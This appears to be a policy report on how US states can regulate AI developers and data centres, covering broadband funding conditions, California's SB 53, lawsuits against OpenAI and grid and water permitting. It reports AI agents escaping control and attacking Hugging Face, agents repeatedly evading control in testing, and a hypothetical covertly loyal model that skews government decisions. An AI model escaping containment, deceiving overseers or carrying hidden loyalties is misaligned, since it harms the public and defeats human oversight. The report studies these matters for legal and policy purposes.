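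In June 2025 NTIA cancelled states' existing plans and made them hold new bidding rounds that favoured cheaper technology, such as satellites. The law firm Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) reported that Congress's audit office later faulted NTIA for not submitting the overhaul to Congress first. The new bids were much lower, which is partly why about $21 billion remained. The programme's administrators call this non-deployment money, because states had expected to spend it on things other than building networks, such as digital skills classes.

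Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". *The AI Preemption Executive Order’s BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) argues that federal law doesn't allow this at all. McGrail works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, but the argument is based on the text of the statute. NTIA may approve a state's proposed use of the money if it is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the programme. It can turn down an overpriced project or one that connects nobody new. The statute doesn't mention AI or let NTIA judge a state by its laws on unrelated subjects.

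The administration's best reply is that AI increases demand for fast internet, so state laws that hold AI back make the new networks less valuable. There is some truth in this, but as McGrail points out, NTIA could use the same reasoning to punish states for their cryptocurrency laws. A condition this far from the programme's purpose needs clear words from Congress under both *Pennhurst* and the major questions doctrine, which applies when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance.

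The state AI moratorium that the Senate removed in July 2025 was also a spending condition, so senators had already rejected much the same idea. The office of Rep. Matsui, a California Democrat, objected in a letter that the Senate text would deprive states of broadband money if they regulated AI.

Trump's clause is also weak on relatedness. A drinking age affects crashes on the highways that Congress paid for, but a law that makes an AI developer publish a safety plan has almost no effect on whether a farm in Nebraska gets an internet connection.

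States would struggle to show coercion, though. McGrail estimates that even the most exposed states would face a one-time loss of only 2 to 3 percent of a year's spending. West Virginia could lose about $570 million, or 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget. California could lose at most $440 million, less than a fifth of one percent of its budget. The CPUC, the state's utilities commission, puts California's total at about $1.86 billion, but Fierce Network, a telecoms news site, reported that $1.42 billion of it was approved for building networks, which the AI clause doesn't affect. The Markup's (2025) higher estimate of California's exposure, $1.8 billion, includes construction money. The clause therefore puts the most pressure on poor rural states and very little on California, which has the most AI companies.

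States may find it harder to get a court to hear these arguments than to win them. Congress exempted NTIA's decisions on the programme from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. Suits against those decisions must go to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., which must uphold the decisions unless it finds corruption, fraud or similar misconduct. States could reply that an action outside NTIA's powers is not a decision under the statute, or that Congress cannot stop courts from hearing a constitutional claim. McGrail thinks these replies might succeed but notes that the Supreme Court has recently read this kind of exception to limits on judicial review narrowly.

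### What the broadband agency has done

NTIA missed its March 2026 deadline for publishing the AI condition. The day before the deadline, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) warned NTIA's administrator, Arielle Roth, that withholding money over AI laws would be "a clear impoundment of appropriated funds". In June, Roth told a House subcommittee that "no final decision" had been made, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

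NTIA's September guidance let states spend some of the leftover money to connect homes that earlier rounds had missed, and it excluded no state over its AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that later guidance would still have to specify which states those laws disqualify. NTIA said it would not issue that guidance until it had a better idea of what the new round would cost. The round could take nine months, until June 2027. One estimate reported by Broadband Breakfast put its cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would still leave at least $11 billion.

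NTIA appears not to have denied any state money over an AI law. It has kept the rest of the money from every state, including those with no significant AI laws, which is awkward for a Republican president. Deb Fischer of Nebraska was among the Republican senators who had pressed for another construction round, and Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) quoted her as wanting the remainder spent on farm technology. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that later in September two other Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, joined Democrats in a letter demanding guidance.

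Even so, the delay is somewhat useful to the administration. States have no published condition to challenge in court, and legislators drafting AI bills still have to guess whether a bill will cost their state its share of the money.

### California takes the money and disputes the terms

NTIA did impose a different condition on broadband money, but it concerns telecommunications, not AI. News coverage sometimes confuses the two conditions because both involve BEAD. California's response to the telecommunications condition shows how such a condition can work before any court rules on it.

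| | AI clause of the executive order | Section 50 of the grant terms |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | AI laws the Commerce Department considers "onerous" | Broadband price rules, net neutrality and similar rules |
| Money at stake | Leftover non-deployment funds | A state's BEAD award |
| Status | No condition published by 30 September 2026 | In NTIA's terms since November 2025 |

Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites and apps. California has the strongest such law in the country. Under Section 50, a state promises not to enforce net neutrality or broadband price rules against any company that receives BEAD money. The promise also covers the company's affiliates, and it applies everywhere the company provides service in the state, not just to the homes that the grant connects.

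Dayen (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that the exemption would last 14 years and cover laws California hasn't passed yet. Most of the state's award would go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX, so the exemption would affect far more people than those in the 270,000 homes and businesses due to be connected.

NTIA's case for Section 50 is better than the case for the AI clause, because it at least concerns broadband. In the grant terms, NTIA (2025) reasons that price rules and net neutrality raise a provider's costs, and that a provider weakened by them in one city might fail to finish its federal project in the next county. NTIA also argues that Congress barred it from regulating broadband prices, so letting states regulate them would contradict Congress's intent. This doesn't follow, because Congress may keep a federal agency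 out of a subject in order to leave it to the states.

California had until 1 November 2026 to accept the $1.4 billion broadband grant. Johnson (2026), in *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*, described advocates urging Governor Gavin Newsom to hold off and consider a lawsuit. One of them, Public Knowledge, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, about 11 times the grant. Even if this opponent's upper estimate were right, refusing the grant to protect people who already had a connection would have hurt those without one.

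The state tried to avoid the choice on 2 November, when the CPUC accepted the award in a letter that disputed the conditions. The commission said it did not read them as requiring California to stop enforcing state law, and that it could not bind the state's other enforcement authorities. It would sign agreements with the companies only once California and NTIA had resolved their disagreements, according to Community Networks, a site that covers local broadband. NTIA replied that the award terms are "the entire agreement" (The Dispute Index, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*, 2026). Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, thought the letter preserved California's legal arguments without changing the terms.

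Van Schewick is probably right, because a party to a contract cannot usually rewrite it in a covering letter. But California can still argue that NTIA had no authority to demand the promise. *Pennhurst* supports that argument, because California joined the programme in 2022, three years before NTIA wrote Section 50.

The condition is already having an effect. California's laws still stand, but construction depends on agreements that the commission has not committed to signing. If it does sign, it must copy NTIA's clause into every agreement word for word. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a memo to the winning companies, says the clause gives them "an enforceable contractual right" and tells them to report any state that changes it. Comcast could then try to hold California to the clause long after Trump leaves office.

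In 2025, before NTIA had written Section 50, California Assemblymember Tasha Boerner shelved a bill to require cheap broadband plans for poor households. She said that Trump's changes to BEAD had created too much legal uncertainty and put $1.86 billion at risk, according to Community Networks' *Whodunit Brewing in California*. New York, by contrast, kept its price cap for low-income households. Its broadband office told Broadband Breakfast in 2026 that every provider must obey the cap, though the state had not yet signed its own agreements with providers.

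Trump's executive order could lead to a similar bargain over AI. Besides the broadband clause, it tells every agency to consider whether it could attach a condition to its discretionary grants, which officials award by choice rather than by formula. States with disfavoured AI laws would have to sign a binding promise not to enforce them while the grant lasts. Each agency would need authority from its own grant statute, and some of those statutes give officials much more freedom than the broadband one does.

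## What authority does California have over the leading AI companies?

California would have more to give up in such a bargain than any other state, because most of the leading American AI developers work there. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, is based in Texas, but xAI did much of its early work in Palo Alto. Microsoft and Amazon are based in Washington state but also employ AI researchers in California.

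Some of California's powers depend on a company being located there. Its employment law protects people who work in the state and voids nearly all non-compete agreements, so a researcher who objects to a project can resign and join a rival the next day. Courts in a company's home state can also hear claims about its conduct anywhere in the world. Under *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), courts elsewhere can usually hear only claims connected to their own state. A company sued in its home state's courts usually cannot move the case to federal court just because the plaintiff comes from another state.

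Other powers require only that a company have customers in the state. On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Highlands County, across the country from OpenAI's offices. He claims that ChatGPT is addictive for young users and that OpenAI does not adequately convey the risks, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Any state where people use ChatGPT could bring a similar case.

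California has little authority over the duties that directors of these companies owe to shareholders, because most of the companies are Delaware corporations and Delaware law governs those duties.

### What SB 53 requires

California's main law for frontier developers is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to do that many. The definition applies wherever the developer has its offices, although California would need some connection to a company to enforce the law against it.

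The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents, and protects its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The company writes its own framework but breaks the law if it doesn't follow it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that California trusts the companies to design their own safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, and gives officials ways to check their claims.

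Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments in the report. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The summaries sent to the office are the only regular information the law gives officials about unreleased models.

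"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
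- evade the control of its developer or user

*California's SB 53*, a guide from the privacy think tank FPF, lists the scale of harm and the model's conduct as alternatives, but the Act requires both.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents cover harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as a loss of control or a theft of model weights that injures or kills someone. They also cover a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027, the office will give the legislature and governor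 an anonymised summary each year.

The Act bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed this group. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, but it covers reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a dangerous project may be legal.

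Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue would probably worry more about the publicity.

### The incidents SB 53 missed

In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied with the law. California's Justice Department would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). Because the law holds companies to promises they write themselves, it gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

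The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned what was happening only when Hugging Face told it. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials nevertheless concluded the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Their conclusion is understandable given the law's wording, which counts a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, and property damage only above $1 billion. Officials could perhaps have treated the escape as a model deceiving its developer, but they would have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

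In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought Governor Newsom should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. Wiener has a point, because SB 1047 also defined incidents more broadly and might have covered an escape that hurt nobody.

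California has since moved partway back towards the bill Newsom vetoed. In 2026 he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. On 18 November his administration recommended going much further (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and, in an emergency, order a company to shut a model down. None of these recommendations is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision belongs to the legislature and the next governor.

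### Suing under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws much older than SB 53. He had served a subpoena on the company on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests on public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, and on the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

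Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the risky practices. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

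The spokesperson was right that the problem is widespread. Johnson (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing. But that does not answer Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, which is probably the strongest part of his case.

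Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He can ask a judge to order a fuller answer, but that takes time. OpenAI had already publicly acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, but an attorney general would find it much harder to investigate a secret arrangement between a developer and the White House, because he might not know what to ask for.

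Private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law too. On 12 November the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

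Much of their evidence comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

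The nonprofits face serious obstacles. A private plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by showing it diverted staff time to respond to the practice, so the four groups may meet it too. They will find it harder to show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves among the practices the groups call unlawful, but no statute bans either one. The executives' warnings prove that the companies know about the danger, but a judge would be reluctant to halt an entire industry because of a forecast. An order about how the companies contain models during testing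 is more plausible, because real intrusions have already happened.

Ordinary tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, has a similar limit. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for negligence, but someone who only fears a future attack generally cannot. Tort law mostly deters companies by making them expect to pay for the harm they cause, which works poorly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay.

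The advantage of a private suit as a check on a president is that it can go ahead even if the governor and attorney general are the president's allies.

### OpenAI's charitable assets

California has had its greatest influence over a developer's internal decisions through charity law. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A charity must keep using the money it is given for its charitable purpose. Because it has no shareholders to object if it doesn't, the state attorney general enforces this rule on the public's behalf. California's attorney general had this power over OpenAI because it operated and held assets in the state, and Delaware's did because OpenAI was incorporated there.

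OpenAI therefore needed both attorneys general not to object when it converted its business into a more conventional company. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". Under terms agreed with the two states in October 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. A foundation committee reviews the models' safety and can halt a release. OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

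These terms constrain OpenAI more deeply than SB 53 does, because they affect who decides whether to release a model and what those people may consider. If a president pressed OpenAI to release a dangerous system, the committee would have clear authority to refuse. But its members would have to be willing to use that authority, and the foundation's board overlapped almost completely with the company's when the deal was made. The committee was already in place when OpenAI's agents escaped in July. Bonta could not demand similar terms from Anthropic, Google or Meta, because they have never been charities.

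### Could the companies leave?

A company that dislikes California's rules can move its headquarters, as Musk did when he took Tesla, SpaceX and X to Texas. OpenAI has promised Bonta that it will stay, but its competitors have not. California would lose much of its authority over a company that moved its staff as well as its headquarters. The company's employees would depend on another state's whistleblower law, and California's courts could no longer hear every claim against it.

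A company that left California would still face regulation. About one in nine Americans lives in the state, and few developers would give up those customers. New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version, described in FPF's comparison of the two states, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and carried fines of up to $30 million. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53 and cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days.

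States without frontier laws can also act. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The other main objection is that California should not set policy for the whole country. Newsom has said openly that he wants influence "beyond our borders" (quoted by FPF), especially while there is no comprehensive federal law. Some of the state's own politicians have been uneasy about this, and Pho reported that eight of California's members of Congress intervened against SB 1047 in 2024.

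The objection is weak against a duty to publish a safety framework, because everyone in the country can read the framework and other states can still make their own rules. It is much stronger against the proposed power to shut models down. A governor could use that power to punish a company that had opposed him, or to help a president who wanted to remove a rival company. People in every other state would also lose access to the model. If California creates such a power, it should require a judge to review each shutdown quickly.

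### Would these laws restrain a president?

These powers all apply to companies, so they affect a president only through what the companies publish, report or refuse to do. SB 53 also makes several allowances for the federal government.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to assess the danger that the military will use its model in a lawful cyberattack. Unlawful federal activity is not excluded, but to assess that risk a developer would have to predict that its own government customer would break the law. The definition also leaves out most of what people fear from a president with too much control over AI. Such a president could use a model to spy on opponents or choose which of them to prosecute without injuring 50 people or destroying $1 billion of property.

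Developers may also redact published documents to protect national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not similarly permit redactions in the summaries of internal use that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, although federal secrecy law might still keep information out of them.

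Federal standards can replace California's only for incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if it is at least as strict, and a developer can then choose to follow it. That developer might report incidents only to the federal government, so California might not learn of them. But a developer that broke the federal standard would also violate SB 53, and the office would have to withdraw its approval if the standard became too weak. A president therefore could not use this provision to replace California's reporting rules with lax ones.

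SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity. This clause is the one most useful to a president, because an agency could require secrecy in its contract, and the developer could then argue that it was unable to publish what California required.

Suppose a developer trains a version of its model to favour the president and secretly gives it to a federal agency. The agency uses the model to decide which fraud tips to investigate, and the model ranks tips about the president's allies too low.

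| Duty under SB 53 | Would it expose the model? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | No. It covers catastrophic risk, not political bias |
| Transparency report | Possibly, but the report would not have to mention the bias |
| Summary of internal use | No. The agency is using the model, not the developer |
| Incident report | No. The model has injured nobody and is doing what its developer intended |
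| Ban on false statements | No. It covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework |
| Whistleblower protection | Possibly, if an employee knows and is willing to speak |

Of the disclosure duties, the transparency report comes closest to covering the project. The agency is a third party, so giving it the model counts as deployment even if nobody else can use it. But the developer could call the project an evaluation, which the Act does not treat as deployment. It could also decide that the changes were too small to be a substantial modification, since each large developer explains in its own framework how it makes that judgment. Even an honest report might list only "ranking fraud tips" as an intended use. If the contract required secrecy, the developer might publish nothing.

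An employee is therefore the most likely person to reveal the model. If the developer had skipped a required transparency report, SB 53 would protect a member of its safety team who told the attorney general. An engineer on another team would have to rely on the general whistleblower law. If the project were classified, either could face federal prosecution for disclosing it, and California could not prevent that. State officials may also pass whistleblower reports to the federal government, so an employee who reported the president's favoured model would have to trust them not to do so.

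With a tip, the attorney general would at least know what to demand in a subpoena. If the developer had told its customers that its models were politically neutral, he could also sue it for deception under the Unfair Competition Law.

California could make finding hidden loyalties depend less on one employee being willing to come forward. It could require developers to tell a state office, in confidence, about every customised version of a frontier model they supply, and have independent testers check those versions. These checks would fit naturally into the testing that Newsom's administration recommended in November. California would also need to remove or narrow the exception for federal contracts. The rule would have to cover customised models for banks and hospitals as well as federal agencies, because a rule aimed only at federal customers would probably violate intergovernmental immunity.

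## How much control over AI computing do states have through land, electricity and water?

A data centre, a building full of computers, needs land, electricity and usually water, and state and local officials make most of the decisions about all three. The biggest AI sites draw, or will soon draw, about a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. California can demand documents from an AI developer in San Francisco, but most of the largest new data centres are in other states. OpenAI uses a site in Abilene, Texas, and Anthropic uses one that Amazon built in rural Indiana. When Trump asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, he mostly left decisions about land, electricity and water to state and local officials.

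### From proposal to operation

| What a developer needs | Who usually decides | Main federal role |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning for the land | City or county | None on private land |
| Air permit for generators | State or local air agency | Sets minimum standards |
| Water and wastewater | Local utility and state agency | Permits for filling wetlands |
| Electricity service and rates | Utility, usually under a state commission | None over retail rates |
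| Use of the interstate grid | Grid operator or owner of the lines | Approves the rules |
| A new power plant | State or local siting authority | Licences nuclear and most hydroelectric plants |
| A new transmission line | State siting authority | Can approve some lines that a state refuses |

Zoning is usually the first control that applies to a new data centre. Cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state, which can take them back. A bill in Georgia, for example, would stop every local government in the state from permitting data centres until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a New York policy research centre. Neighbours can also sue over zoning decisions. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for more than 30 data centres in Prince William County, because the county had not advertised its hearings properly.

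The air permit matters because data centres keep generators for power cuts. The developer of a 635-megawatt site near Massena, New York, plans 316 diesel generators. State agencies issue most air permits under the federal Clean Air Act, which sets minimum standards and generally lets states set stricter ones.

Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a state can block certain federal permits by refusing to certify that a project meets the state's water quality standards. But many data centres don't need these permits.

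The local utility then has to work out whether it can supply the site. If that requires a new power plant or transmission line, state officials must usually approve that too, and opponents get another set of hearings.

### The electricity and water one site needs

A data centre that drew one gigawatt all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, or about 7 TWh if it averaged 80 percent of that load. Customers in Maine buy between 11 and 12 TWh a year, so at full load this one site would use about three-quarters as much electricity as the whole state does now. In New York, which uses roughly 150 TWh a year, it would add about 6 percent.

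Water use depends much more on design. If the site runs at full power and a fifth of its electricity goes to cooling and other equipment, the computers use about 7 TWh a year. Evaporative cooling often takes around 1.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, or 12.6 billion litres a year, about as much as 30,000 American households use at home. An efficient design that needs only 0.2 litres per kilowatt-hour would use as much water as 3,400 households. Some sites recirculate water in sealed pipes and cool it with air, so they use very little, though they often need more electricity. These figures exclude water used at power stations.

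A state that refuses water can often push a developer to use a different cooling system, but it may not stop the project. Electricity gives the state more leverage, because a developer that doesn't use the grid has to build a power plant, which needs its own permits.

### Who controls the electricity

In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of power sold to a utility across its border. Congress gave that job to a federal agency, later replaced by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), in the Federal Power Act of 1935, which divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC regulates transmission across state lines and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales to the final customer, power plants and local distribution. Most of Texas has its own grid, so FERC has little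 authority over wholesale sales there.

A data centre that connects to a high-voltage line is hard to place in this division because it is a retail customer, which states regulate, but it uses interstate transmission, which is federally regulated. FERC had never claimed authority over connecting retail customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

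On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to claim authority over how large electricity users connect to the interstate grid. The secretary can propose a rule and require FERC to consider it, but he cannot make FERC adopt it. *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, a guide by the law firm White & Case, explains that Wright wanted federal terms for connecting customers of 20 megawatts or more directly to that grid. He said states would keep control of retail sales and the siting of power plants. State regulators still opposed him, because whoever sets the connection terms has a large say in which projects go ahead and when.

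On 18 June 2026, FERC told the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large customers or change them. It set the threshold for a large customer at 50 megawatts, not the 20 Wright wanted. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) judged that FERC had stopped short of the administration's wishes. FERC still wanted grid operators to finish studying a request within 60 to 90 days.

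FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), sent to the grid operator PJM, argues that FERC has authority over how engineers study whether the grid needs upgrades before a large data centre connects. The cost of those upgrades goes into transmission rates, which FERC regulates. The order acknowledges that states still regulate the terms of retail sales, which companies may make those sales, and "any siting decisions and construction associated with the large load project". A data centre could therefore pass its federal study in 60 days and still lack state approval for a site.

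The Department of Energy (2026) applauded the decision, and states also had reason to be relieved. One energy lawyer told Bloomberg Law that nothing FERC proposed impeded state authority, though he expected legal questions about the grid operators' responses (*Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders*). But FERC did not rule out claiming wider authority later. It left Wright's proposal open for areas without a regional grid operator, and Commissioner David LaCerte warned that if states and grid operators moved too slowly, "we will not hesitate" to use the commission's full authority over transmission.

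FERC's next big decision favoured the states. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., expects peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. PJM wanted the power to cut off large customers that had not brought enough new generation to match their demand. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) described the issue as now largely up to the states. Texas already had a 2025 law requiring many new large customers to be ready to lose power in a grid emergency before households do.

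In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). The proposal is still before FERC.

There is a good case for more federal control, because some of a data centre's costs fall on people in other states. Virginia can approve one and collect the taxes while customers in New Jersey pay part of the cost of a tighter regional grid. States also sometimes want federal regulators to do more. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order did not settle who pays for grid upgrades (Howland, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, 2026).

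### Moratoria, cancelled projects and special tariffs

Fourteen states had considered a moratorium, or temporary ban, on large data centres by June 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute. They included Republican-led Oklahoma, South Carolina and Georgia. Most of the bills had only been introduced.

Maine's legislature was the first in the US to pass a moratorium on large data centres. The bill would have paused sites of more than 20 megawatts until November 2027. It passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April because it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay that was expected to bring jobs. She supported a pause in principle, and she signed a separate law that bars data centres from a state business incentive, according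 to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

New York became the first state to impose a pause on large data centers. In June its legislature passed a one-year pause for sites of 20 megawatts or more. The bill also ordered an environmental study, but the study was due no sooner than 18 months after enactment, so the pause could have ended before the study was finished. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that raised the threshold to 50 megawatts. The order stops state agencies from approving discretionary permits for up to a year and exempts smaller facilities, such as those serving hospitals and universities, according to Quartz (2026).

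New York has almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*), but its pause affects plans for a huge number of them. The law firm Linklaters reports that by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid. Running constantly, those sites would use about 105 TWh a year, or roughly 70 percent of the electricity the state uses now. Many of them would not have been built even without the pause, because developers often file requests in several places and build in one.

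Local governments have probably stopped more projects than states have. A developer wanted to build a 300-megawatt site in Lysander, a town near Syracuse. In May 2026 the town board unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium at a meeting that more than 350 residents attended. Groton, Connecticut, and Bangor, Maine, have also adopted moratoria or bans.

National figures for blocked projects are rough and somewhat old. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Most of that money was for delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The news site Heatmap counted at least 25 cancellations after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. The trend is more reliable than either total, because developers often announce investments they only hope to make.

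Other states allow data centres but make them pay more of their costs. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that more utilities are adopting special tariffs for large customers, which are published prices and terms approved by the state commission. New data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. After the commission approved that tariff in July 2025, requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Virginia approved a similar minimum charge for its largest customers that November.

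Ohio's tariff removed more than half of the requested capacity without banning anything. Most of the removed capacity was probably speculative, so the tariff mainly showed how much of the requested capacity was real and did less to reduce AI computing.

### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

A permit requirement achieves little if officials let a company build before it has the permit. In 2024 xAI opened Colossus, a data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, about four months after starting work. The local utility could not supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines and ran them without air permits. Local health officials accepted that turbines staying less than a year did not need permits.

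By spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed xAI's project, had photographed 35 turbines at the site from the air. In July the county granted a permit for 15 of them. By then xAI had been training models there for about ten months.

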